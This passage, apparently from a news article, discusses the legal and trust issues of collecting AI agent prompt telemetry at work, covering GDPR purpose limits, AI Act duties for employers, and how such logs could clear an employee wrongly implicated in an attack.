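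The GDPR restricts reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. A company that told its staff it was logging prompts to detect attacks could not simply use those prompts in performance reviews. If it used an AI system to evaluate workers based on this telemetry, that system could count as high-risk under the AI Act. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

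Justin D'Souza, chief executive of the company behind Agent Beacon, told Help Net Security that developers need to trust companies to use this telemetry responsibly. He plans to add controls over sensitive fields and limits on who can read the data. His company benefits if developers accept monitoring. Trust is a practical concern as well as an ethical one, because developers who expect their managers to read every prompt may switch to a personal account or an unregistered agent, leaving the security team with no application records.

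Workers can also benefit from a good record. In the RedScalar attack, GitHub's log made a user appear responsible, but the agent's telemetry could show that they were not. An employee under suspicion should be able to obtain such evidence, so the access rules should allow requests from the people recorded in the log as well as from investigators.
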